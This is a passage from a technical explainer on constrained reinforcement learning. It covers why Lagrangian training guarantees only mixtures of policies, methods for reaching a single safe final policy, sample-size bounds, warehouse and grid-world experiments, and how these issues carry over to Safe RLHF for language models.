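At the end, the learner converts the occupancy measure into a single policy by the division described in the previous section.

The paper also claims that one pass is enough because an agent that nearly maximises the adjusted reward is nearly a best response. The three-route example contradicts this. Suppose the current policy is "left" and λ is 1. Only the left zone has a positive violation, so the adjusted reward is 1 − 1 = 0 for the left route, 1 for the right and 0.8 for the middle. The learner picks "right", which scores only 0.5, although the middle route scores 0.8 and the even mixture scores 1. The linear approximation is never below the true score, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true score, but the policy that maximises it may score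 much lower.

A learner that makes one pass per round goes left, then right, then left again. A higher multiplier doesn't help, because even at λ = 1,000 the adjusted reward after a left round is still 1 for the right route and 0.8 for the middle.

Several passes do better in this example. Starting from "left", the learner approaches the even mixture, with 2/3 of its weight on the left route after two passes, 60% after four and about 50.5% after 100. However, the stopping test never succeeds if the tolerance is below λ/2. The current mixture always puts more than half its weight on the route that breaks a limit, and the adjusted reward subtracts λ for every minute in that zone. The measured gap is therefore still more than λ/2 after 100 passes, when the true shortfall is only about 0.005λ.

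With other rewards, the passes can lead to the wrong answer. The usual convergence proofs for Frank–Wolfe assume that the objective has no kinks. In *Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Symmetric-NMF under Simplicial Constraint*, Zhao and Gordon (2017) construct a problem with a kink on which the algorithm fails from almost any starting point. Their problem is purely geometric, but it matches the learner's task. Suppose a central path has a reward of 0, and paths one metre to its left or right have a reward of −3. The average sideways displacement must be zero, and the multiplier is 5.

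Whenever the current mixture is to the right of centre on average, the adjusted reward adds 5 for each metre of displacement to the left. The left path then gets −3 + 5 = 2 and the central path gets 0. The learner keeps adding left and right paths, and its expected reward approaches −3, although the central path is safe and has the highest reward before adjustment. With a multiplier of 0.5 instead of 5, the left path gets only −2.5, and the learner chooses the central path immediately. Raising the penalty for violations can therefore stop this learner from finding the safe path.

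### How many test episodes the choice needs

The choice depends on estimated scores. Suppose that an episode has H steps, and each step has a reward and costs between 0 and 1. Sengupta and colleagues give the number of test episodes per policy that keeps all T estimates within ε of the true scores with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ (1 + 2λ̄)² H² / (2ε²) × ln(2T/δ)

For H = 1, λ̄ = 1, ε = 0.05, T = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is

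(9/0.005) × ln(4,000) = 1,800 × 8.294 ≈ 14,930

episodes per policy, or about 1.5 million in total. The number of policies matters little, since with 10,000 of them each would need about 23,200 episodes. The multiplier matters much more. At λ̄ = 10, each of 100 policies needs about 730,000 episodes, because the score multiplies any error in the costs by λ̄.

The proof of the formula has a gap because it treats the estimated score as an average of one score per episode, while the program averages the costs over all episodes before taking the positive part. For the even mixture of left and right, the average in the proof would approach 1 − λ̄/2, but the true score is 1.

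A different argument closes the gap. The error in the score is at most the error in the average reward plus λ̄ times the largest error in an average cost. Bounding each of these averages separately gives

n ≥ (1 + λ̄)² H² / (2ε²) × ln(2T(m + 1)/δ)

For two constraints and the same settings, this is about 7,500 episodes. The published number is therefore more than enough in this case.

### What the theorem guarantees

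Let L* be the value of the game, meaning the score that the best mixture can secure against every permitted multiplier. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy π satisfies

score(π, λ̄) ≥ L* − (ν + 2ε + J)

The three error terms come from three steps:

1. The mixture D̄ of all T policies is near-minimax with a gap of ν, so its score is at least L* − ν. The earlier averaging argument still applies because mixing policies can never lower the expected score, but it requires the learner to come close to a best response in each round.
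2. The average score of the T policies is lower than the mixture's score by an amount J, which the paper calls the Jensen gap. At least one policy scores as high as the average.
3. Each estimate is off by at most ε. The program may underestimate the best policy by ε and overestimate the one it chooses by ε, so it loses at most 2ε.

More training can reduce ν, and more test episodes can reduce ε. The Jensen gap need not shrink with either. Expected reward averages exactly over a mixture, so the gap comes entirely from the penalty:

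J = λ̄ × (average worst excess of the policies − worst excess of the mixture)

The Jensen gap J is λ̄ times the excess that cancels when the policies are mixed. If training alternates between left and right, the policies' worst excesses average 0.5 and the mixture's worst excess is 0, so J is λ̄/2. Since L* is 1, the theorem guarantees a score of at least 1 − λ̄/2 − ν − 2ε. The left route scores 1 − λ̄/2.

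Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be positive, but expect it to be smaller in practice than in the worst case because the score is piecewise linear. They give no measurements. Piecewise linearity removes the gap only if all the policies lie on the same linear piece, for example because each policy's largest violation is of the same limit. Left and right break different limits, so they lie on different pieces.

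According to the theorem's second part, if the chosen round's D is itself a mixture, some policy in it meets the same bound. The proof replaces the mixture's score with the average of its members' scores. This is valid for the usual Lagrangian but not with the positive part, because a mixture can then score higher than every policy in it. For example, the even mixture of left and right scores 1 at every multiplier, while each of its two members scores 1 − λ/2.

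The second part of the theorem holds if the learner converts its result into a single randomised policy, because there is then only one policy. In the three-route example, a learner that gives a true best response at any positive multiplier returns a policy that goes left or right with equal probability. This policy scores 1, and the Jensen gap shrinks towards zero as more rounds return it. The cancellation then happens between the episodes of one policy, as it does after the occupancy conversion. If the learner returns deterministic policies, the cancellation appears in the Jensen gap.

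### Taking the positive part of each policy first

The intuition about non-negative averages is correct if the program computes each policy's worst excess before averaging over the policies. If this average is κ, at least one policy has a worst excess of κ or less. By Markov's inequality, the probability of drawing a policy with a worst excess above 10κ is at most one in ten. If κ is zero, every policy that the mixture can draw is safe.

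*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* takes the positive part at the level of the policy too. In this work, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) study a supervisor that chooses a controller for each episode, possibly at random. They point out that taking the positive part even earlier, for each observed cost, gives a different and more pessimistic constraint. The table shows the worst excess in the three-route example when the positive part comes at different stages:

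| Choice of route | After averaging over policies | For each policy | For each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of "left" and "right" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One policy that goes left or right with equal probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle route | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the learner may use only deterministic policies, taking the positive part for each policy leaves the middle route as the only feasible choice. In training, the multiplier starts at zero and, with a step size of 0.1, rises by 0.05 whenever the learner goes left or right. It never falls, because slack now counts as zero. Once it exceeds 0.4, the left and right routes score less than 0.8 and the learner takes the middle route in every later round. This happens after at most nine unsafe rounds, so over 1,000 rounds the average excess is at most 0.0045.

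If randomised policies are allowed, the policy in the table's second row is also feasible, and it earns more than the middle route. In a problem small enough for the occupancy conversion, the converted optimal mixture always meets a requirement of this kind, so the requirement does not reduce the achievable reward or rule out any behaviour that was optimal before. A designer who objects to a full minute in a danger zone has to limit the cost of each episode.

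When each policy's excess is counted separately, a mixture's score is again the average of its members' scores, so there is no Jensen gap and some member scores at least as high as the mixture. The learner's task becomes harder, however, because it must now maximise R(π) − λX(π) over single policies. No fixed reward per step adds up to this quantity, so a standard algorithm cannot maximise it directly. With three routes, the learner can compare them one by one, but it cannot compare every policy that a neural network can represent.

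### When a good score means a small violation

A high score doesn't by itself show that a policy is safe, because a large reward can make up for the penalty. Suppose that the chosen policy π has a score of at least R* − Δ at the multiplier λ̄, where R* is the reward of the best mixture within the limits, and let x be the policy's worst excess. Rearranging the score gives λ̄x ≤ R(π) − R* + Δ. As in the earlier bound for mixtures, R(π) can exceed R* by at most Sx, where S is the sum of the optimal multipliers, and so

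x ≤ Δ/(λ̄ − S) if λ̄ is greater than S

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a simpler form of this result for one constraint. If the multiplier is at least twice its optimal value, the violation is at most 2Δ/λ̄.

In the two-action example, a small multiplier leads the selection rule to choose a policy that violates the constraint. The threshold is 0.2, R* is 0.2 and S is 1. At a multiplier of 1.03, the average from the earlier training cycle, "always risky" scores 1 − 1.03 × 0.8 = 0.176 and "always idle" scores 0. The rule therefore chooses "always risky", which has five times the allowed cost. Its score is 0.024 below R*, so the bound on its violation is 0.024/(1.03 − 1) = 0.8, which equals its actual violation. At a multiplier of 2, "always risky" scores −0.6, so the rule chooses "always idle".

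Pandit and colleagues observed the same effect in a simulated building. Each day, the supervisor chose one of eight thermostat schedules to save energy while keeping discomfort within a limit of 10 kelvin-hours. This unit combines how far and for how long the temperature leaves the comfortable range. The optimal multiplier was 0.31. When they capped the multiplier at 0.1, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours throughout, and energy use was well below that of the best policy within the limit. With caps of 5 and 10, discomfort settled close to the limit. A cap of 100 also worked, but energy use was slightly higher because the algorithm explored more.

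Their usual cap is 2/d, where d is the margin by which some policy stays below the budget. With losses between 0 and 1, the optimal multiplier is at most 1/d, so the cap is at least twice the optimal multiplier. In the selection rule of Sengupta and colleagues, λ̄ is the average multiplier from training, and the theorem does not require it to be larger than S.

A larger multiplier cannot repair the theorem's bound in the three-route example. No route earns more than 1, so S is 0. With the theorem's error terms, the bound on the excess becomes

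x ≤ (ν + 2ε + λ̄/2)/λ̄ = (ν + 2ε)/λ̄ + 0.5

Raising λ̄ shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The selection rule would rank the middle route above the left and right routes at any multiplier above 0.4, but it can only select from policies that training has produced.

### The warehouse experiment

Sengupta and colleagues report better results from a simulated warehouse. An agent goes through the storage slots one at a time and either leaves each container in place or sends it to a human or robot station, to be emptied or filled with items from other containers. The aim is to empty as many containers per hour as possible. Four constraints limit the number of larger containers on the floor, the load on human stations and the load on robot stations, and set a minimum ratio of containers being emptied to containers being filled.

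An episode lasts ten simulated days, with 1,440 decisions per day. In each round, the learner trains for 30 episodes with deep Q-learning. A neural network estimates the future reward of each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The regulator uses the usual signed violations, so the experiment does not test the Frank–Wolfe learner.

The multipliers for larger containers and robot stations stayed at or near zero, while the other two rose and fell as the policies broke and met the limits. Some rounds still produced a single policy that met all four constraints, and this happened consistently in 20 runs with different random seeds. The table compares one such policy, which the researchers describe as representative, with random actions and with a policy trained only for throughput. Negative slack means the policy breaks the limit.

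| Measure | Feasible single policy | Random actions | No constraints in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers emptied per hour | 20.52 | 9.19 | 61.81 |
| Slack, larger containers | 362.62 | 359.15 | 370.62 |
| Slack, ratio of emptied to filled | 10.81 | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| Slack, human stations | 83.21 | −32.99 | −563.23 |
| Slack, robot stations | 258.23 | 571.01 | 743.68 |

The feasible policy empties more than twice as many containers as random actions do, but only a third as many as the policy trained without constraints, which achieves its throughput by heavily overloading the human stations. The comparison leaves out the mixture's throughput, so it doesn't show how much reward the warehouse would lose by switching from the mixture to the single policy.

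These results are good evidence that a training run can pass through safe policies even when its guarantee covers only the mixture. It is unclear how often this happens in other tasks. Only two of the four limits affected training much, although two are enough to make every policy fail in the three-route example. Sengupta and colleagues say that their theory does not guarantee a feasible single policy. Their theorem bounds the chosen policy's score, but they only sketch how one might bound its violation.

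### Tighter thresholds and a second test

For users who need to meet the limits exactly, Sengupta and colleagues recommend the stricter training thresholds described earlier, and Kitamura and colleagues mention the same adjustment. Stricter thresholds can also bring a safe policy into the mixture. If the designer lowers both limits in the three-route example from 0.5 to 0.49 minutes, left and right can each have a probability of at most 0.49, so the optimal mixture takes the middle route 2% of the time.

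Ordinary training also finds this route. With a step size of 0.1, a left round and a right round now raise both multipliers by 0.002, whereas previously their effects cancelled out. After about 200 rounds, both multipliers exceed 0.2 and the learner takes the middle route, then repeats it about once every 50 rounds. An operator can select the middle-route policy by testing the stored policies against the original limits.

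A larger reduction in the limits guarantees a safe policy whenever the costs are non-negative. With m constraints, at least one policy in any feasible mixture stays within m times every limit. The designer can therefore divide every limit by m before training, and any mixture that meets the lower limits contains at least one policy that meets all the original ones. In the three-route example, the limits become 0.25 and the optimal mixture takes the middle route half the time. The method fails if no mixture can meet the lower limits, and the safe policy may earn as little as "always idle" does in the two-action example.

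The operator should also test the chosen policy again on new episodes, because choosing the best of many estimates favours policies that were lucky in the first test. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and each of 100 policies causes one unit of cost in 25% of its episodes and none in the rest. If each policy is tested on 100 episodes, about 15 policies would appear to meet the threshold. If the operator picks one of these and runs 1,000 new episodes, the probability that it appears to meet the threshold again is about 0.0001.

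The second test needs relatively few episodes because it covers only one policy. For two costs between 0 and 1 per episode, 738 new episodes give at least a 95% probability that neither true cost is more than 0.05 above its measured average. The operator can accept the policy if both averages are at least 0.05 below their limits. If the policy fails and the operator tries another, the 5% risk of error must cover all the attempts, so each test needs more episodes. In the three-route example with the original limits, the left and right policies would both fail, and further testing could not produce a policy that takes the middle route.

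## Can training be made to end at one safe policy?

Testing the stored policies helps only if training has produced an acceptable one. Another approach is to change the training so that the policies stop alternating and settle on one that meets the constraints. The operator can then keep the last policy and delete the rest. A training method has last-iterate convergence if the current policy's shortfall in reward and its violation of each constraint both approach zero as training continues. The violation is measured for the current policy alone, so slack in earlier rounds can't offset it.

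### Why small steps are not enough

In the two-action example, the learner jumps between "always risky" and "always idle" because it gives a best response in every round. It could instead make a small change to p, the probability of the risky action. A common method applies the change to the log-odds, ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps p between 0 and 1:

new ℓ = ℓ + η(1 − λ)

new λ = λ + η(p − 0.2), or zero if the result is negative

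Both values would stop changing at p = 0.2 and λ = 1, where the policy is optimal, but they circle this point instead of reaching it. While λ is below 1, p rises, and once p exceeds 0.2, λ rises too. By the time λ reaches 1, p is well above 0.2, so λ rises past 1, which pushes p down below 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, each turn takes about 157 rounds and, near the balance point, is about 13% wider than the last.

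### Regularised updates

Müller and colleagues damp these swings by adding a term to the Lagrangian:

τ × (entropy of the policy + ½ Σᵢ λᵢ²)

Entropy measures how random a policy is. In the two-action example it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero for a deterministic policy and highest at p = 0.5. Since the learner maximises the Lagrangian, the entropy term gives it a bonus for randomising. The regulator minimises the Lagrangian, so the second term discourages high multipliers. The updates are then:

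new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(η Q(s, a))

new λᵢ = (1 − ητ) λᵢ + η (Cᵢ(π) − αᵢ), kept between zero and a cap

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, minus the costs weighted by the current multipliers, plus the entropy bonus, from taking action a in state s and then following π. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1. The factor 1 − ητ shrinks every multiplier slightly in each round. Ding, Wei and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme in 2023, with a proof for one constraint. Müller and colleagues simplified the policy update and proved convergence for any number of constraints.

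To see the effect of entropy alone, take the two-action example with an entropy weight of 0.1 and no shrinkage of the multiplier. The log-odds update becomes

new ℓ = (1 − 0.1η) ℓ + η(1 − λ)

The multiplier stops changing only at p = 0.2, where ℓ = ln 0.25 = −1.386. The log-odds then stop changing at λ = 1 − 0.1 × (−1.386) ≈ 1.139. This multiplier is higher than before because it must also offset the bonus for randomising more. With a step size of 0.1, each turn is now about half as wide as the last, so the process settles at the policy that takes the risk 20% of the time. The entropy bonus shrinks the log-odds by 1% in every round. This shrinkage outweighs the outward drift near the balance point as long as the step size is below about six times the entropy weight.

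Shrinking the multiplier as well makes the distance from the balance point halve in about 77 rounds instead of 164, but it also moves the balance point. The multiplier now stops changing only when p − 0.2 = 0.1λ, which gives p ≈ 0.308 and λ ≈ 1.081, so the final policy's cost is more than 50% above the threshold. Reducing both regularisation weights to 0.01 lowers the cost to about 0.210.

The general proof tracks Φ, a measure of distance from the solution of the regularised problem. Φ is the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the solution's, weighted by how often the solution visits each state. The second is half the squared distance between the current multipliers and the solution's. Without regularisation, the learner's and regulator's updates have opposite effects on Φ, which cancel except for an error proportional to η². Regularisation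 multiplies Φ by 1 − ητ in each round, so the effect of the starting distance shrinks towards zero and the accumulated error stays proportional to η/τ.

The designer therefore needs τ to be small, so that the regularised solution is close to the original one, and η to be much smaller than τ. For a final error of ε, Müller and colleagues choose τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁶. The number of rounds then grows like 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

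In the three-route example, an entropy weight of 0.1 leads to a policy that goes left 46.8% of the time, right 46.8% and through the middle 6.3%. Its expected time in each danger zone is 0.468 minutes, so it meets both limits and both multipliers stay at zero. This single policy passes a policy-by-policy audit. As with the occupancy conversion, though, most episodes still break a limit, with about 94% including a full minute in one of the zones.

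### Optimistic updates

Optimistic updates also damp the swings, by anticipating them. The regulator replaces the current violation with twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the violation was 0.15 in the last round and is 0.10 now, the regulator uses 0.05, so it starts to ease off before the violation is gone. The learner adjusts its own update in the same way.

In the small-step version of the two-action example, this makes each turn about 12% narrower than the last instead of 13% wider. The Lagrangian is unchanged, so the process approaches p = 0.2 and λ = 1 with no bias from regularisation.

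Moskovitz and colleagues applied optimistic updates to constrained reinforcement learning in 2023. According to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the method worked well in experiments, but the proof covers only a hypothetical version and assumes that the program knows the task completely. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues had tried a related idea with deep neural networks, setting the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. Their method also worked in experiments but has no convergence guarantee.

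### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian raises the price of a violation within a round, while the learner is still choosing its policy. In the notation used here, the learner maximises

R(π) − (1/2β) Σᵢ ([λᵢ + β(Cᵢ(π) − αᵢ)]+² − λᵢ²)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An extra unit of cost i now has a price of [λᵢ + β(Cᵢ(π) − αᵢ)]+, which increases with the violation. This also limits the credit for slack, because the price is zero once the slack exceeds λᵢ/β.

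In the two-action example with β = 10 and a multiplier of zero, the learner raises p until the marginal penalty, 10(p − 0.2), equals the reward of 1, which gives a randomised policy with p = 0.3. The update rule in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) then raises the multiplier by β/2 times the violation, here to 0.5. The next policies have p = 0.25 and p = 0.225, so the excess over 0.2 halves in every round. If a constraint has more slack than λᵢ/β, the rule halves its multiplier, however large the slack.

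The drawback is that the learner no longer faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the penalty weight depends on the expected cost of the policy it is choosing. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* solves each round with a Frank–Wolfe method. The squared penalty has no kinks, unlike the score of Sengupta and colleagues, so the failures described in the previous section do not arise. Lu and colleagues instead improve the policy in small steps and recalculate the penalty weight as the policy's costs change.

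### Dual descent

Dual descent keeps the entropy bonus but solves the learner's problem almost completely in each round. The bonus makes the best response unique and lets it change gradually with the multiplier. In the two-action example with an entropy weight of 0.1, the cost falls smoothly from 0.73 at a multiplier of 0.9 to 0.5 at 1.0 and 0.27 at 1.1, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 as the multiplier passes 1. A program that adjusts the multiplier in small steps can therefore stop where the cost is 0.2.

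The table shows a run with a step size of 0.1, starting from the multiplier that began the five-round cycle:

| Round | Multiplier | Probability of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 1.080 | 0.311 |
| 10 | 1.117 | 0.237 |
| 20 | 1.135 | 0.206 |
| Limit | 1.139 | 0.200 |

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* derives a safe step size of τ(1 − γ)³/m, where γ is the discount factor and m is the number of constraints. The safe step size is 0.1 in the one-decision example, where γ is zero. It falls to 0.0001 if γ is 0.9, which means each time step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

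After the last round, the program solves the learner's problem once more at the final multipliers and returns the resulting policy. In an earlier example, a final best response was either useless or unsafe because randomising did not improve the learner's objective. With the entropy bonus, the best response at a multiplier of 1.139 is the 20% policy.

The same paper examines how accurately the program must solve the learner's problem. If the multipliers change slowly, the previous policy is already close to the new best response, so one improvement step per round is enough. This removes the compute-heavy inner loop but requires more rounds.

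### Limiting the strong violation

Efroni and colleagues had left open whether Lagrangian methods could limit the strong violation while learning an unknown task. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave a partial answer in 2023, showing that with the augmented Lagrangian, the strong violation and the total of positive reward shortfalls both grow like √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

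However, the method needs a policy known to stay strictly below every threshold, and a lower bound on its slack. The paper's example is a race car that stays well inside the track but may be very slow. The agent first runs this policy repeatedly to learn about the task, so that the policy still has slack in every estimated model the program later uses. In a task with five states, five actions and five steps, where the safe policy has a slack of 1 and must keep half of it, the formula gives about 300,000 preparatory episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the slack quadruples this number.

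In 2024, the regularised method of Müller and colleagues removed the need for a known safe policy. A strictly safe policy must still exist, and the theorem's settings depend on how much slack that policy has. The tradeoff is a much weaker bound on the strong violation, which grows like T^0.93.

Zuo and colleagues obtain a much smaller bound by tightening the training thresholds by a safety margin, which shrinks as the program learns more about the task. The violation in round t is then at most

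[learning error + regularisation error − margin]+

The errors in this bound eventually shrink at least as fast as the margin, so a large enough margin covers them in every later round, and those rounds add nothing to the strong violation. Earlier methods also used margins, but compared only the total margin with the total error, so a cautious round could still offset an unsafe one.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the strong violation now stays below a fixed number however long training lasts. That number may be very large, because the proof allows every early episode to break a limit by the greatest possible amount. This early period can last for a number of episodes that grows at least as fast as the ninth power of the episode length, which is about two million for five-step episodes.

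The margin also reduces reward. The margin shrinks like t^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds, and the total reward shortfall can grow like T^(5/6).

A second theorem shows that if the designer sets the margin and the regularisation weights in proportion to a small error ε, then after about (1/ε⁴) ln(1/ε) rounds the final policy has no violation and a reward within about ε of the optimum. In the two-action example, regularisation weights of 0.01 led to a cost of 0.210. Lowering the training threshold by 0.02 reduces the cost to about 0.190, below the real threshold of 0.2.

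### How the guarantees compare

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* compares published methods by the number of policy-gradient evaluations they need to reach a final error of ε. Each evaluation calculates how to change the policy to improve its score. The table includes some of these methods and a dual-descent method that Ying and colleagues published in 2022. The last three rows show the paper's own results. The rates leave out logarithmic factors and apply to problems small enough to list every state.

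| Method | Constraints | Evaluations grow like | Factor when ε halves | Every state must be a possible start | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Several | 1/ε² | 4 | Yes | Solves an inner problem in each round |
| Ding, Wei and colleagues | One | 1/ε⁶ | 64 | Yes | Keeps every action's probability above a minimum |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 | No | Episodes of fixed length |
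| Lu and colleagues | Several | 1/ε⁶ | 64 | Yes | Solves an inner problem in each round |
| Dual descent, accurate inner solution | Several | 1/ε² | 4 | No | Solves an inner problem in each round |
| Dual descent, one policy step | Several | 1/ε⁵ | 32 | No | Needs many more rounds |
| Dual descent, one policy step and a good first policy | Several | 1/ε³·⁵ | about 11 | No | Must solve the first round accurately |

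The paper calls the requirement on starting states a coverage assumption. A delivery robot that always leaves from the same dock does not meet it, so the theory applies to many more tasks without the assumption.

Some other methods in the comparison need only on the order of ln(1/ε) evaluations, but each of these results either covers just one constraint or holds only when ε is very small.

A method with a better rate may not take less work to reach a realistic accuracy, because the rates leave out factors that depend on the task. All the methods also assume that some policy stays strictly below every threshold. If the best such policy has very little slack, the multipliers may have to be large and training may take much longer.

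### Large state spaces

A robot with a camera needs a policy that can respond to images it has not seen before. Most of the theory for large problems uses log-linear policies, which describe each state and action by a list of features. The policy scores each action by a weighted sum of its features and chooses it with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Training adjusts one weight per feature instead of one probability for each state and action.

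The features may be unable to represent the update the theory calls for, which introduces an approximation error. For a final error of ε, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* requires this approximation error to be at most proportional to ε⁴, and it reports that the method of Lu and colleagues requires ε¹⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these limits are one part in 10,000 and one part in 10 quadrillion.

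Tran and colleagues also account for exploration, since an agent in an unknown task has to estimate values from its own experience. Their analysis separates errors in representing the policy from errors in evaluating it, so the same proof works with different estimation methods. The number of episodes needed depends on the number of features, or a similar measure of complexity, not on the number of states.

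Tran and colleagues also improve the rate for small tasks with exploration, from the 1/ε¹⁴ implied by Müller and colleagues' earlier analysis to 1/ε⁶. The earlier proof needed a cap on the multipliers that grew as ε shrank, which forced the regularisation to be very weak. Tran and colleagues show that a fixed cap is enough, so stronger regularisation can give the same accuracy with faster convergence.

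Their guarantee weakens if the policy class fits the updates imperfectly. Ignoring constants, an error of e in fitting the policy adds H^(5/3) × (e/ξ)^(1/3) to the final error, where H is the number of steps and ξ is the slack of some strictly safe policy. For ten-step episodes with ξ = 1, where the total cost is at most 10, a fitting error of 0.001 adds about 4.6. Engineers rarely know this error when they train a neural network, let alone keep it that small.

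### What the experiments tested

Most of the experiments use tasks small enough for researchers to compute the exact solution and measure how far each policy is from it. Müller and colleagues used the five-state task described earlier and averaged the results over five runs. They tried six settings for each algorithm and reported the best. They did not use their theorem's settings for these results, because the benefit of regularisation would then have taken many episodes to appear.

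Zuo and colleagues generated random tasks with 20 states, five actions, five steps and one constraint, and ran each algorithm with five random seeds. Their method kept violations close to zero, while an unregularised method and an earlier regularised one oscillated and kept adding to the strong violation. With fixed thresholds, their method earned slightly less reward than the earlier regularised one. When they removed regularisation from their own method, it oscillated strongly. But they multiplied the safety margin from the theory by 0.00001 to avoid excessive caution, so the results don't test the margin that their proof relies on.

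The first experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* uses the two-action example with a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.2. An ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated for 1,000 rounds, but dual descent with one policy step per round settled close to the optimum after 950 rounds and 50 final policy steps. Both regularisation weights were 0.01, which should leave a violation of about 0.01 by the calculation above.

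The same paper also uses two grid worlds. In one, with 21 states, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a chasm. In the other, with 25 states, it must reach a treasure while avoiding two mines. The comparison includes five earlier last-iterate methods, among them those of Ding, Wei and colleagues, Müller and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues. For each method, the researchers tried several settings and picked the one with the highest reward among those with a final violation of at most 0.001.

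The new method converged fastest and without oscillating. It was tuned over only four settings, against 75 for some competitors, so extra tuning does not explain its lead. But every state in both grid worlds was equally likely to be the start, so the tests satisfied the coverage assumption that the new theory does not need.

Tran and colleagues trained log-linear policies for 15,000 updates on a small artificial task with unknown dynamics. The regularised policies fluctuated much less than the unregularised ones, whether the agent used only fresh data or reused old data. The plots show one run for each type of data, because averaging many runs could hide the oscillations. A separate comparison over 30 random seeds measures fluctuations within each run.

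These tasks are far from the robot control problems for which engineers use neural networks. Lu and colleagues come closest, with tests on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety limits. They report that their method performed about as well as PPO-Lag and CPO, two established methods for training neural networks under constraints. This suggests that the augmented Lagrangian is practical at that scale, but their proof covers only tables of action probabilities and log-linear policies. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* leaves large control tasks to future work, and Tran and colleagues do the same for neural networks. An engineer who trains a network with any of these methods still has to test whether the final policy meets the safety limits.

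### Keeping every episode's policy safe

Last-iterate convergence allows unsafe policies earlier in training. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but a robot that learns in someone's home can do harm in any episode.

To keep every policy within the limits from the start, a learner usually needs a baseline policy that stays within them by a known margin, as in the work of Li and colleagues and in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. It also needs an upper bound on how far any new behaviour could exceed the limits, so that it can try new behaviour rarely enough to stay within them on average.

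Suppose the agent in the two-action example knows that idling has zero cost and the risky action has a cost of at most 5. It can safely take the risky action with probability 0.2/5 = 0.04. As it gathers data, it replaces 5 with a pessimistic estimate, which is the average observed cost plus a margin for uncertainty. If the average is 1 and the margin is 1/√n after n tries, the probability rises to 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.182 after 100 tries and to about 0.198 after 10,000. The policy's true expected cost stays below 0.2 throughout, as long as the estimate stays above the risky action's true average cost. The method of Efroni and colleagues subtracts the margin instead, so its early policies are slightly unsafe.

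Caution slows learning at the start because the agent tries the risky action in only about 4% of episodes. How often it can do so also depends on how much of the allowance of 0.2 the baseline leaves unused. If the baseline's cost were 0.15 instead of zero, the agent could initially take the risk in only about 1% of episodes. If the baseline used the whole allowance, the agent could not safely try the risky action at all.

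## Does the problem arise when language models are trained under safety constraints?

Developers use the same Lagrangian methods to train language models. A language model is a randomised policy. The state is the user's prompt and the text written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and an episode ends when the response is complete. A developer normally releases one version of the model, so a guarantee for a mixture of versions from training does not cover the released version. Even if that version meets its safety constraint, overcautious responses to some prompts can offset harmful responses to others.

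### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a safety constraint. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model R(x, y) then scores how helpful response y is to prompt x, and a cost model C(x, y) scores how harmful it is, with positive values for unsafe responses and negative values for safe ones.

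Dai and colleagues start from the requirement that every response should cost zero or less. Reinforcement learning methods cannot easily guarantee this, so they replace it with a limit on the average over prompts and responses:

average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

A larger constant d makes the limit stricter. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating a multiplier.

These costs can be positive or negative, like the sideways displacement in the earlier example, so very safe responses can offset very harmful ones. A cost of C corresponds roughly to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−C) that an annotator would label the response unsafe. Responses with costs of −5 and −10 have probabilities of about 0.7% and 0.005%, so both are almost certainly safe, but the second offsets twice as much harm.

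### One released checkpoint

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that developers deploy the last checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from training, so convergence of the average is often not enough. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, add that one cannot average the parameters of a large model. A program can compute such an average, but the theory averages policies, not parameters.

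In principle, the exact conversion from the occupancy measure works here, because an operator can compute the probability that each checkpoint gives to the text written so far. To choose the next token, the operator would average the checkpoints' next-token probabilities, weighting each checkpoint by its share of the mixture times the probability it gives to the text so far. The combined model would give every response the same probability as the mixture does, but the operator would have to run every checkpoint for every token.

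### What the penalty for leaving the starting model changes

RLHF usually also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting version, partly to stop it from producing poor text that happens to score well. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each prompt, this is the average of ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the current model's responses, where π₀ is the starting model. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy is then

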